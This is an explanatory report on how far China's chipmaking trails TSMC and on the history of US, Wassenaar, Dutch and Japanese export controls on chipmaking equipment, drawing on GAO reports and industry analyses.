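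The design's shorter connections save energy, and Huawei claims cuts in power use of 41% to 66% for different parts of the processor. But stacking does not get more transistors out of each wafer, as a new generation traditionally has. It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has folded. Downing (2026) notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower chip is mostly cache memory and input/output circuits.

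Huawei uses the processor only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and the models above it. The online analyst took this as a sign that few of the finished stacks work, although a company might also reserve its best chip for its most expensive phones. Much of the public discussion of Chinese yields relies on indirect evidence like this.

### Three years, five years or no date yet

TSMC was making 7 nm phone processors by late 2018. Estimates of how long China took to match it vary because people choose different milestones.

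- **First chip sold: about four years.** SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022. One was the Bitcoin-mining processor that is the subject of TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*. A factory can sell such simple chips before its process is ready for anything more demanding.
- **Volume production: about five years.** Huawei released the Mate60 Pro in August 2023, nearly five years after the first phones with 7 nm chips from TSMC. SemiAnalysis has also put the lag at 7 nm at five years.
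- **Chinese equipment only: no date yet.** Eight years have passed since TSMC's first 7 nm phone chips, and SMIC still depends on foreign machines for its own.

The lag is longer at 5 nm. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process but lost access in late 2020, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Six years later, no teardown has found a chip SMIC made on an equivalent process.

Comparisons of finished chips suggest a smaller gap. In 2024 some commentators used teardowns of Huawei phones to argue that SMIC was only three years behind TSMC, but Paul Triolo, an analyst of China's technology policy, disputed this. More recently, Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, puts the Kirin 9050 Pro about three years behind Apple's chips, compared with four years for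 the previous model.

These figures are poor estimates of SMIC's lag, because a processor's speed depends on Huawei's designers as well as on SMIC's factory. Designers can also hide a weaker process in speed comparisons by letting the chip use more power. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt.

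### From two generations to three

In 2024 G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said that China was two generations behind, as it had been five and ten years earlier. The evidence fits his claim for 2019 and 2024. In 2019 SMIC's best process was 14 nm and TSMC's was 7 nm, a gap of about two generations if the process names are treated as actual lengths. In 2024 SMIC was at 7 nm and TSMC at 3 nm, two steps apart in TSMC's sequence of processes. If Hutcheson was also right about 2014, China had lost ground since 2007, when GAO's figures put it one generation behind.

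The remark is now out of date. TSMC has since moved to 2 nm, while SMIC has improved its 7 nm process but not reached the next step, a 5 nm-class process. If TSMC begins producing A14 in 2028 as planned, SMIC will be four steps behind, or three if its N+4 process succeeds by then.

### Memory chips

Chinese memory makers are closer to their rivals in some respects but still behind. Ahmad and Wagner found main-memory (DRAM) chips from both Samsung and the Chinese company CXMT in the most expensive version of the Mate 80. The CXMT package dated from November 2025 and had roughly the density of the generation other makers call 1z. A cheaper version of the phone had Samsung chips from the next generation, 1a, which has been in volume production since 2022. That puts CXMT at least one generation and three years behind. It is about three generations behind the newest DRAM, since the leading makers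 have followed 1a with 1b and 1c. Huawei can still use either supplier in the same model of phone, so the lag matters less for phone memory than for processors. The comparison does not cover the stacked memory that AI processors need, which is harder to make.

### Chipmaking equipment

The equipment gap varies by type of machine. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese companies now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and film-deposition machines, although KLA specializes in inspection. China is far weaker in lithography. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, identifies Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines. The company reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and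 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. Reuters' source said the Chinese machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Until they can run reliably over thousands of wafers, SMIC's advanced production will depend on ASML's machines, which need specialist maintenance about every six months.

China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had completed a prototype machine early that year. According to Asia Times, the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to produce chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Production in 2030 would come at least ten years after TSMC's, since TSMC was supplying Huawei with chips made using EUV before the 2020 cut-off.

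In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a separate prototype of an EUV light source. It produces 15 watts, and the company says 90% of its components are Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A dim source takes longer to expose each wafer. The startup expects to reach mass production in three to five years, but the full machine also needs extremely precise mirrors to steer the light. It can't use lenses because almost every material absorbs EUV light.

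Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that experts in South Korea doubted China could develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China had announced a DUV machine several years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. The experts' forecast does not necessarily conflict with the 2030 target, because a government that accepts high costs could make some chips on a slow, unreliable machine years before a commercially viable one exists.

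### The estimates side by side

Each date in this table is the date of the evidence or the milestone. Figures marked "calculated" in the source column are derived from the source's data.

| Measure | Estimate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named generations behind TSMC | 3 (7 nm class against 2 nm) | Late 2026 | Calculated from TSMC's process names |
| Logic density behind TSMC's N2 | About one doubling | June 2026 | Calculated from Ahmad and Wagner |
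| First 7 nm chip sold | About 4 years behind | 2022 | Calculated from Ahmad and Wagner |
| 7 nm in volume | About 5 years behind | 2023 | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 nm on Chinese equipment only | Not achieved; at least 8 years behind | Late 2026 | Calculated from TSMC's first 7 nm phone chips |
| 5 nm in a product | Not found; at least 6 years behind | Late 2026 | Calculated from Ahmad and Wagner |
| Phone processors | About 3 years behind Apple | October 2026 | Bernstein, cited by IT之家 |
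| SMIC's 5 nm cost and yield | 40–50% dearer; yield as low as 20% | March 2025 projection | American Enterprise Institute |
| Advanced wafer output | Fewer than 20,000, presumably a month | February 2026 | Nikkei, cited by TrendForce |
| DRAM | Roughly level with rivals' 1z | November 2025 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| Immersion DUV machines | About 5 a year, against ASML's 130 | August 2026 | James |
| Chips from a Chinese EUV machine | Official target 2028; insiders expect 2030 | December 2025 | Reuters, cited by Asia Times |
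| Commercially viable Chinese EUV machine | Unlikely within ten years | October 2026 | Experts cited by Jo |

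## The US practice of keeping China two generations behind

By 2001, US officials used a two-generation lag as a working limit on the chipmaking equipment companies could sell to China. No law or regulation contained the limit, and three government departments denied that it was policy. China's best factories narrowed the gap to less than two generations anyway. Other countries sold similar equipment, and the US government approved most sales and did not check how buyers used the machines.

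### What officials told GAO

In March 2001 two senior officials told GAO that the government had an undocumented practice of using export controls to keep China's chip manufacturing at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art. They were the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and the head of the technology security directorate at the Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The under secretary repeated the account in January 2002, after leaving office, and the chairman of an industry advisory committee agreed with it.

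The practice set a relative limit, which loosened as the leading edge advanced. Based on GAO's figures for American companies, the finest process it would have allowed was 0.35 micron in 1999, 0.25 micron in 2001, 0.18 micron in 2003 and 90 nm in 2007. A company could therefore sell a 0.25-micron machine in 2001 that officials should have refused in 1999. China's best factories were at the limit in 1999 and one generation ahead of it in each of the later years.

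Commerce's list of controlled goods, rather than the two-generation practice, determined which machines needed a licence. The list had a fixed threshold of 0.50 micron, four generations behind a leading edge of 0.13 micron. In 2001 a 0.25-micron machine needed a licence because it was finer than the threshold, but officials who followed the practice could approve it because it was two generations behind the leading edge.

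### The departments' denial

In January 2002 the Commerce, Defense and State departments all told GAO that the government had no policy of keeping China two generations behind. They pointed instead to the export regulations, which did not mention generations. Officials considered each application individually and generally approved it, but they would take longer to review, or refuse, exports that would directly and significantly help China's military in areas such as anti-submarine warfare and air superiority.

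The Defense Department asked GAO to delete a sentence calling the objective undocumented, "because the objective does not exist". The State Department argued that the government's licensing decisions, such as its approval of Motorola's factory in Tianjin, disproved the supposed policy. But by GAO's count the factory's equipment was two generations behind, so approving it was consistent with the practice.

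Commerce's reply was inconsistent. In its general comments, it denied that the government used licensing to keep China two generations behind, but in its detailed comments it said that certain exports "are limited to two generations behind state-of-the-art levels" because of national security or other concerns about a particular sale. Commerce added that it had several times approved more advanced equipment for wholly owned subsidiaries of US companies in China.

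The day after Commerce signed its reply, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association testified to the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, that the practice was a "U.S. policy objective" and that the objective was "not being met" because chipmaking equipment was readily available around the world. The association wanted looser controls, so it had an interest in calling them a failure. But it had no obvious reason to invent the objective, and other companies told GAO that the practice existed.

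These accounts are consistent if officials used two generations as a rule of thumb, applying it to some sales and waiving it for others. The departments could then truthfully say it was not government policy, while companies could still lose sales because of it. Companies also had no way to look up the rule or challenge it. GAO took no position on whether two generations was the right limit, but recommended that the departments analyse the question, choose suitable criteria and write them down.

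Officials had a practical reason to want such a rule. The regulations required them to judge whether a particular export would make a significant contribution to China's military. GAO agreed that no single machine would, but was concerned about the combined effect of many sales. An official who considers each machine separately may approve all of them without deciding whether the whole industry should advance that far. A limit measured in generations gives officials a common standard, but only if someone tracks the industry as a whole.

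Neither Commerce nor Defense had studied the combined effect of these exports, although a Defense Department directive called for an annual assessment. Commerce replied that its analysts followed the Chinese industry continuously. But US trade officials in Shanghai, the centre of China's chip industry, welcomed GAO's visit as a chance to learn about the industry. They had lacked the resources to complete their own study.

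### How licence conditions worked

Selling China only older machines would not hold the lag by itself, because factories could fine-tune them. The government therefore attached conditions to most licences. According to GAO, these could specify:

- the feature size of the chips that the factory could make
- the types of chips it could not make
- the customers it could or could not supply.

Suppose a US company applied in 2001 to sell a 0.25-micron machine to a factory in China. Officials could approve the sale because the machine was two generations behind, and add a condition that the factory make nothing finer than 0.25 micron. If the factory's engineers then tuned the machine to produce 0.18-micron features, the factory would be only one generation behind. Nothing in the machine would prevent this, so the limit would depend on the factory obeying the condition.

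The US exporter held the licence and had to pass its conditions on to the factory. US officials had to visit the factory to confirm that it was complying, but they had made no such checks on chipmaking equipment in China in the five years before GAO's report. The Commerce official in charge of enforcement testified in January 2002 that the Chinese government dictated the schedule of visits. Most of the visits China had allowed were to inspect high-performance computers that the United States no longer controlled, and 700 checks were still outstanding.

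Conditions on customers would have been hard to enforce even with regular visits. Manufacturers in Taiwan and China told GAO that they would make as few as 3 to 25 wafers for a single customer. SMIC was planning to make 45,000 wafers a month, so an order of 25 would be less than 0.1% of that output. An inspector could easily confirm a machine's location, but would need the factory's sales records to find an order that small, and the named buyer might be acting for someone else.

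The Defense Department objected that GAO had no evidence that any factory had broken its conditions. That was true, but nobody had inspected the equipment, so the lack of known violations was weak evidence of compliance.

### Approvals and refusals

GAO published figures for licence applications to sell chipmaking equipment and materials to China in fiscal years 1997 to 2000. Figures marked with an asterisk are remainders calculated for this report.

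| Outcome | Equipment, by number | Equipment, by value | Materials, by number | Materials, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 64.6% | 98.8%* | 78.3% | 71.7%* |
| Returned without action | 26.1% | 0.8% | 13.0% | 27.8% |
| Refused | 9.3%* | 0.4% | 8.7%* | 0.5% |

Licensing looks much stricter by number of applications than by value. The government refused about one equipment application in eleven, but these were mostly small orders. Over four years, the refused applications were worth only about $6–8 million out of a total of nearly $1.6 billion.

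The refusal rate probably understates the effect of the controls. Commerce returned an application if the company did not answer its questions within 20 days, and some of the sales in those applications may never have happened. The figures also leave out any sales that companies did not pursue because they expected a refusal. The Defense Department also pointed out that an approval could come with restrictive conditions. Still, a system that approved almost 99% of equipment by value was unlikely to hold back a whole industry.

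The State Department argued that without any controls, China would have obtained better equipment sooner and with fewer restrictions on its use. GAO declined to speculate about this. State's argument is plausible for equipment that only US companies made or that other governments also restricted, but much weaker where a Chinese factory could buy a similar machine elsewhere.

### The sale that ETEC lost

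In 2001 the Californian company ETEC had an order from SMIC for an ALTA 3000, a machine that writes the patterns on lithography masks. The US licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought a machine from Micronic, a Swedish company. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced machine, the ALTA 3500. GAO based this account on information from ETEC and SMIC.

The delay did not help preserve a two-generation lag. The ALTA 3000 was for making products with 0.35-micron features, three generations behind the leading edge of 0.13 micron, and the ALTA 3500 was for 0.25 micron, two generations behind. Officials following the practice could have approved either machine. SMIC got its equipment anyway, a US company lost a sale worth several million dollars, and the United States lost the chance to put its own conditions on the machine.

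It is hard to know how common such cases were. GAO asked members of the equipment makers' trade association for examples of sales they had lost to foreign competitors because of refusals. They offered six, and GAO could verify two: ETEC's and a sale that Emcore, a New Jersey company, lost to a German competitor in 1998. Emcore's machine was for chips made from compounds such as gallium arsenide, to which the count of generations does not apply.

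### What a foreign availability study tests

US law provides a way to examine this problem formally. In a foreign availability assessment, the Commerce Department investigates whether buyers can get a controlled item from other countries so easily that a US control is ineffective. According to GAO, the item must meet four tests:

1. It is available in fact, not just in a catalogue or a development plan.
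2. It comes from a source outside the United States.
3. It is available in sufficient quantity.
4. It is of comparable quality.

SMIC's purchase from Micronic shows that a Swedish mask writer was available in fact, and suggests that it was good enough to replace ETEC's, at least for SMIC. But one sale doesn't show whether Micronic could have supplied enough mask writers for every Chinese factory that wanted one.

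An assessment also does not test whether an item is dangerous. A machine could be very useful for making missile parts and still pass all four tests. The US control would then be failing, and the government would have to either persuade the other suppliers to restrict sales too or give up the control.

As of 2002, according to Commerce officials and the trade association, nobody had conducted such a study of chipmaking equipment since 1987. The industry told GAO it had not asked for another because the last one took several years and was out of date when it appeared. It expected a new study to find that Chinese factories could buy all the equipment they needed from non-US sources. A table the Defense Department sent to GAO partly supports this. It lists at least one foreign supplier country for every type of controlled equipment and material, but gives no information about quantity or quality.

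Commerce doubted that a study would achieve much, because all the producers were in Wassenaar Arrangement countries. But those countries did not share US concerns about selling this equipment to China. In May 2006 Commerce confirmed that it had not started an assessment and that industry had not requested one. GAO closed its recommendation as "not implemented".

GAO was more lenient in 2008, when it accepted that Commerce was getting similar information from advisory committees, licence applications and public comments, and did not need a formal study for the time being. For example, when Commerce planned new controls on goods for military use in China, it asked the public about foreign suppliers and then cut its list from 47 items to 31.

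### Trusted buyers: the Validated End-User programme

By 2008 the best factory in China was one generation behind US companies, yet the US government was making it easier for selected factories there to buy equipment. Under the Validated End-User programme, which the Commerce Department introduced in June 2007, approved companies in China could receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each sale. The department wanted to simplify trade with buyers it knew well and spend more time investigating others.

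To apply, a company listed the goods it wanted and the sites where it would use them, and agreed to visits from US officials. Commerce checked the company's ownership, its record with earlier licences and any relevant intelligence. A committee from several departments then had to approve the application unanimously. Approval had no expiry date, but the committee could revoke it by majority vote.

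Commerce approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three of them could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: SMIC, Hua Hong NEC and the Chinese subsidiary of the US equipment maker Applied Materials. SMIC was China's most advanced chipmaker, so it would have been an unlikely choice under a strict two-generation limit. In December 2007 SMIC licensed IBM's 45 nm manufacturing technology, which was then at the leading edge.

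Some form of the limit may have survived in the terms of each approval. According to GAO, these terms could restrict the type and technical parameters of the chips a company made with its new equipment. Commerce kept the terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether SMIC's approval included a limit on feature size, or what that limit was.

Like the licence conditions, the programme relied on visits that the United States could not freely make. In October 2007 China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese organizations from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. GAO recommended suspending the programme until the two governments agreed on rules for visits. The US Commerce Department refused, arguing that it could use a 2004 agreement covering checks on licensed goods.

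That agreement had allowed more checks than before, but they were still limited. In fiscal years 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them (62%) required a check after delivery. Commerce did not let GAO publish the number of checks US officials carried out, saying this could help companies evade the controls. The public record therefore does not show how often the government enforced its conditions.

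By June 2008 only one of the three approved buyers had received any equipment through the new programme, and about 94% of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China still went under ordinary licences. Some suppliers found that using an existing licence involved less paperwork. SMIC left the programme in 2016 at its own request. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, speculates that SMIC had begun or was planning to work with the Chinese government in a way that would have broken the rules.

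### Etching equipment comes off the list

In July 2014, the industry finally requested a foreign availability assessment for anisotropic plasma dry etching equipment, which uses electrically charged gas to cut material away in one direction, leaving straight walls. The Defense Department had helped add this equipment to the Wassenaar list in 2000, when the main suppliers were the United States and Japan. In 2002, the department described it as necessary for all state-of-the-art electronics, commercial or military.

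The trade association now argued that China was making comparable equipment itself. Commerce opened an assessment in September 2014, met with other departments and consulted exporters. Its officials also visited a company in China that made the equipment and a foundry there that used a Chinese-made etching machine. In February 2015, Commerce announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the equipment met all four tests and that keeping the control would be ineffective. The process took less than seven months, whereas industry remembered it taking several years in the 1980s.

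The foundry visit mattered because building a machine is easier than getting a chipmaker to rely on it. In 2008 GAO had found that factories such as SMIC's were still testing advanced Chinese equipment and not yet using it to make chips for sale. Chinese equipment made up about 3% of the equipment that China's chipmakers bought in 2006. US controls on foreign etching equipment therefore did not prevent Chinese companies from bringing their own from testing to comparable quality.

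Commerce could not remove the equipment from the international list on its own, so it asked the State Department to propose the change to the other Wassenaar members. In the meantime, in May 2015, Commerce allowed US companies to sell the equipment to civilian users in China without individual licences, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2015). The other members agreed, and Commerce took the equipment off its own list in September 2016.

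After that, licensing covered very little of the trade in US chipmaking equipment. Khan found that US companies filed only seven licence applications to export such equipment to China in 2018, and that the government approved all of them. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. Khan attributes the growth partly to the looser controls, and also suggests that Chinese companies were expanding quickly and stockpiling equipment in case of future bans.

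### A loophole for lithography machines

Lithography machines remained on the list, but the way it defined feature size left out some of the most capable ones. As Khan explains, the 2020 version covered machines that could print features of 45 nm or less. It calculated that figure with a formula:

minimum feature size = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and a larger value gives a sharper image. ASML's best immersion DUV machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nm and had a numerical aperture of 1.35. The formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm, so these machines fell just outside the control.

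The formula estimates what a machine can print in a single exposure, so it does not account for multi-patterning, which SMIC later used to make 7 nm chips on machines of this kind. US companies sold few lithography machines, so the gap in the list mattered mainly for the other countries that used the same definition.

### From generations to buyers

In 2018 the US government began to tighten its controls, mainly by restricting particular buyers. That October it put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker, on the Entity List over the alleged theft of trade secrets from its US competitor Micron. According to Khan, Applied Materials' staff left Fujian Jinhua's new $6 billion factory the same day, and engineers from other suppliers soon followed, including those from the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines were of little use without US equipment for other steps. Fujian Jinhua halted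 production in 2019.

Executives at several Japanese equipment makers told Reuters that they would not sell to Chinese companies on the US list, partly to avoid a US backlash. In 2001, by contrast, the foreign supplier Micronic had taken the sale that ETEC lost. A Chinese factory that lost its US suppliers could no longer count on Japanese or European ones to replace them, even if those companies made similar machines.

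In 2020 Commerce ended the exemption for civilian buyers in China and extended its controls on sales to military users. In September it told US suppliers that they needed licences to sell equipment to SMIC, saying that the company sold chips to the military. Under these rules, Commerce could block a sale because of who the buyer or its customers were, even if the equipment was more than two generations old. The government publicly abandoned the idea of a relative lead only in 2022, when it adopted fixed technical limits for advanced chipmaking in China.

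## How membership of export-control regimes affects the gap

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that agrees on which chipmaking equipment needs an export licence, and some accounts treat this as a cause of China's lag. *《瓦森纳协定》调整下中国半导体产业发展的思考* (Zhang, 2020) argued that China's chip industry was bound to suffer after Wassenaar added lithography software and technology for finishing large silicon wafers to its list in December 2019. When new US controls on chip-design software and two advanced chip materials took effect in August 2022, Pan's *New US export controls block China from achieving its semiconductor ambitions* noted that Wassenaar covered the same items and that China was not a member.

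The Wassenaar Arrangement has no rule requiring members to keep non-members two generations behind, and it cannot stop a member from selling to China.

### What the members agree to

Wassenaar's founding document, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), leaves almost every decision to national governments. The process works like this:

1. The members agree by consensus on a list of goods, and each member controls exports of those goods under its own law.
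2. When a company applies to export a listed item, its own government decides. The document calls this the "sole responsibility" of each member.
3. A government that refuses a licence for reasons relevant to the regime reports the refusal to the other members.
4. Another member may still approve the same sale. If it does so within three years of the refusal, it has to tell the others, at the latest within 60 days.

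The Wassenaar Arrangement has no "no undercut" rule, so a member may sell what another member has refused to sell and only has to report the sale.

The reports contain little information. In 2002, GAO found that for about three-quarters of listed goods, members reported refusals only twice a year and did not name the buyer. They reported approvals only for goods on two shorter lists of sensitive items, which included just one of the 26 types of chipmaking equipment. If the United States had refused to sell a lithography machine to a factory in Shanghai, a Dutch official could have learned from the reports that a sale to China had been refused, but not the name of the factory.

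Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was much stricter. It included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Members agreed not to export listed goods to China or the Soviet bloc, and any exports the rules allowed needed unanimous approval in advance. One government could therefore block another's sale. The Arms Control Association notes that Wassenaar's members lack this power. CoCom also named its targets, whereas Wassenaar, under its founding document, will not be "directed against any state or group of states".

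CoCom ended in 1994, and China's lag then fell from 6.5 generations in the mid-1990s to 3.5 by 1997. Foreign companies were also investing heavily in Chinese factories, so this does not prove that CoCom's end caused the catch-up. But if exclusion from Wassenaar were holding China back, the lag should not have shrunk so quickly in the regime's first years.

### Where the two-generation rule came from

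A rule keeping non-members two generations behind would need a limit that moves with the leading edge and applies to particular countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document contains neither a moving limit nor a country-specific one, and it does not mention generations. The arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2018) sorts goods by type, such as special materials or electronics, not by destination. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), which represents US chip companies, calls the dual-use list "destination agnostic," meaning that members add an item because of its military uses, regardless of the buyer.

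The limits for lithography machines are fixed lengths, so they do not automatically follow the leading edge. Members negotiated changes that loosened the threshold from 0.50 micron in 2002 to 45 nm by 2020.

The two-generation limit was a US practice. The Commerce Department told GAO that constraining China's access to chipmaking equipment was not "a specific objective of this regime".

GAO's report may have added to the confusion by also using the phrase "two generations" in its discussion of Wassenaar. It found that American, European and Japanese officials were licensing equipment for China at least two generations *more advanced* than the 0.50-micron threshold, meaning equipment for 0.25 micron or finer. If members had treated the threshold as a ban rather than a trigger for licensing, they would have held China about four generations behind.

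Press reports from the time described the controls as much stricter. In 2001, Wang and Teng's *Wassenaar Arrangement slows growth in China's semiconductor industry* reported that 30 nations, including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, had banned exports of 0.18-micron equipment to China. Wassenaar had no power to impose such a ban, but US officials who followed the two-generation practice would have refused to license this equipment, because it was only one generation behind the leading edge. Wang and Teng probably mistook a US practice for a joint decision. Even if other governments had informally agreed to the same limit, it did not last, because China's best factories had reached 0.13 micron by 2003.

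### Members who did not share US concerns

According to GAO, the United States was the only Wassenaar member that considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a cause for concern. GAO had met only the US, Russian and Japanese delegations, a narrow basis for a statement about 33 countries. The Defense Department also objected that other producing countries were "always willing to discuss concerns". But the Commerce Department, which disputed much of the report, repeated GAO's statement almost word for word in its own suggested text. The members' sales to China also support GAO's statement.

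The clearest example dates from May 1998, when the US government refused to let Emcore sell a machine to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute because it feared the institute would divert the machine to military use. Such machines grow very thin crystal layers from a vapour, and manufacturers use them to make chips for missiles and satellites as well as for civilian products. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent machine. The United States protested formally to Germany, as it did several times over this issue, but it had no power to stop the sale.

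German officials probably knew about the US decision when they made their own, and disagreed with it. The case involved the only type of chipmaking equipment on Wassenaar's sensitive lists, for which members reported each refusal separately and named the buyer.

GAO found German machines of the same type at two other institutes, in Beijing and Nanjing, to which the United States had also refused exports. The Beijing institute was also using arsine and phosphine, two gases that the United States had refused to sell it. An official there said the gases came from European and Japanese companies. GAO did not verify this, and the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting the same chemicals to China, so some of the supply may have been smuggled.

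The United States had licensed similar crystal-growing machines for other Chinese buyers, so its dispute with Germany was partly about which buyers to trust. A common list of goods could not settle that. A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that a "no undercut" rule would be the only realistic way to reduce the competitive pressure on members to approve such sales.

The State Department defended the regime by arguing that GAO had identified no sale inconsistent with Wassenaar's purposes. GAO replied that members reported too little for anyone to judge, and that each member decided for itself what those purposes required. The department also argued that China would have obtained better equipment sooner without controls. That argument concerns the effect of controls rather than membership, since governments can refuse a licence for any destination, including another member.

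### What China loses by being outside

Non-membership has three real costs for China.

The most direct effect of non-membership is extra licensing. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, members generally require a licence to export listed goods but make some exceptions for other members. Chinese buyers are therefore more likely than buyers in member countries to face paperwork and delay. Delay can lose a supplier the sale even when approval is likely, as happened with ETEC's attempted sale to SMIC.

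Wassenaar's reporting system, which covers only exports to non-members, also applies to China's purchases. Members keep the reports confidential, so China cannot see them.

The third and potentially most important disadvantage for China is that it has no say over the list. Wassenaar makes decisions by consensus, so as a member China could have blocked the December 2019 additions that worried Zhang and any later proposal aimed at its chip industry. That veto power gives governments that want stricter controls a strong reason to keep China out.

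Joining the Wassenaar Arrangement would not entitle China to buy controlled goods from other members, who have no duty to supply them. Nor would it protect China from national measures such as the US Entity List. Russia was a founding member, but the United States and its allies still cut off most of its chip imports after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Membership would also do little about the other obstacles Zhang lists, which include the technical difficulty of making chips, the enormous investment required, and a shortage of people with experience in equipment, design and manufacturing.

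### Taiwan is outside the regime too

Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips but is not a member of Wassenaar. Khan explains that it cannot join because of its legal status, although it bases its own control list on Wassenaar's. Israel and Singapore also have significant chip industries and are not members. Russia and India are members, as a table published by the WTO shows, but neither is close to the leading edge.

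EUV lithography machines show how little membership matters. They are on Wassenaar's list, so the Dutch government can control exports to any buyer. Taiwan and China are both non-members, but TSMC has EUV machines and SMIC has none because the Dutch government allows ASML to sell them to Taiwan but not to China. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association in early 2022, the Dutch government commonly left licence applications for advanced chipmaking equipment unanswered, or attached conditions that made the sale unworkable, rather than formally refusing them. It coordinated this with the United States.

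Taiwan may get better treatment because it follows the regime's rules voluntarily. Suppliers' governments may worry less that machines sold to Taiwan will end up somewhere else. But their main concern about China is how Chinese companies and the Chinese military will use the machines in China, and adopting Wassenaar's list would not remove that concern.

As of 2022, Taiwan's own restrictions placed China in the same restricted category as Iran and North Korea for 12 types of chipmaking equipment, including lithography and etching machines. Taiwan also required its companies' factories in mainland China to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. This generation limit is a Taiwanese investment rule unrelated to Wassenaar.

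### Why controls moved outside the regime

The informal agreement on EUV machines worked within Wassenaar because the machines were already on its list. Controlling anything new was harder, because members would have had to add it to the list by consensus or some would have had to act on their own.

The regime's purpose was one obstacle to consensus. Members had agreed to control goods that matter for weapons. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, most would not have accepted a new control aimed at one country's economic or technological rise. The founding document also promises not to "impede bona fide civil transactions", and most of the chips from any advanced factory go into civilian products.

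Russia's membership was another obstacle to new controls. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide by an AI policy think tank, notes that Wassenaar has more than forty members, including Russia, and requires consensus. After 2022, Russia had a strong motive to block new controls proposed by governments that were arming Ukraine. But the regime did not stop working altogether, and it published an updated list as recently as December 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

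Acting alone was difficult for US allies. In January 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association reviewed the laws of nine other countries with significant chip industries. It found that their controls on specific chip technologies stayed within Wassenaar's list, apart from some South Korean and Taiwanese rules on technology that companies take abroad. A European Union member could go further by declaring that a control was necessary for "public security", but none had done this to restrict chip exports to a particular country.

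Japan was already looking for an alternative in 2021, when an advisory committee recommended that the government seek a new, more flexible regime alongside the existing ones. The cabinet adopted the idea in its strategy that June. The industry association calls this a "plurilateral" approach, in which a few countries coordinate their controls without waiting for everyone else. Japanese officials worried that the existing regimes could not deal with China's military-civil fusion, and they said that controls by a single country did not work.

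The United States nevertheless introduced its October 2022 controls alone. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". If Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced the American equipment, the controls would have failed just as the refusal of Emcore's licence did, but on a much larger scale.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

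Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 more types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's most advanced immersion DUV machines in September. Neither government named China as the target or needed Wassenaar's approval.

The Dutch rule added a test of overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the layer below. It covered immersion machines that fell just outside Wassenaar's 45 nm limit if their overlay error was 1.5 nm or less. Overlay is a better guide than the 45 nm limit to whether a factory can make 7 nm chips with DUV light, because multi-patterning depends on precise alignment.

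The United States also gave its allies a reason to cooperate. US export rules usually apply to a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up a minimum share of its value. In October 2023 the United States reduced that minimum to zero for certain lithography equipment but exempted countries with equivalent controls. Rhodium Group's *All In* argues that the United States effectively claimed authority over foreign lithography machines whether or not they had any real American content. A country that matched the US controls could keep the licensing decisions for itself.

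The effect of these measures on China's progress is less clear. Fuller (2023) blamed SMIC's success in making the processor for Huawei's Mate60 Pro directly on loose US licensing, and expected the Dutch and Japanese controls to make further progress substantially harder. SMIC has since remained in the 7 nm class, which is consistent with that expectation. But the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, after the Dutch rule took effect. Machines with slightly worse overlay did not need a Dutch licence until September 2024, and a skilled factory can use them for multi-patterning too. The controls may have limited the quality of the machines China could buy, but they did not stop it from buying many.

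Other governments have since adopted similar controls. In September 2024 the United States added more chipmaking equipment to its list and dropped the licence requirement for exports to countries with matching rules. Singapore now controls lithography machines using the same limits of 45 nm and 1.5 nm, although it is not a member of Wassenaar. The European Union updated its list in November 2025. *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (Akritidis, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an effort to align EU controls with recent decisions and commitments under the international regimes. Unlike those commitments, the EU list is legally binding and applies directly in every member state (European Commission, *EU list of dual use items*, 2025).

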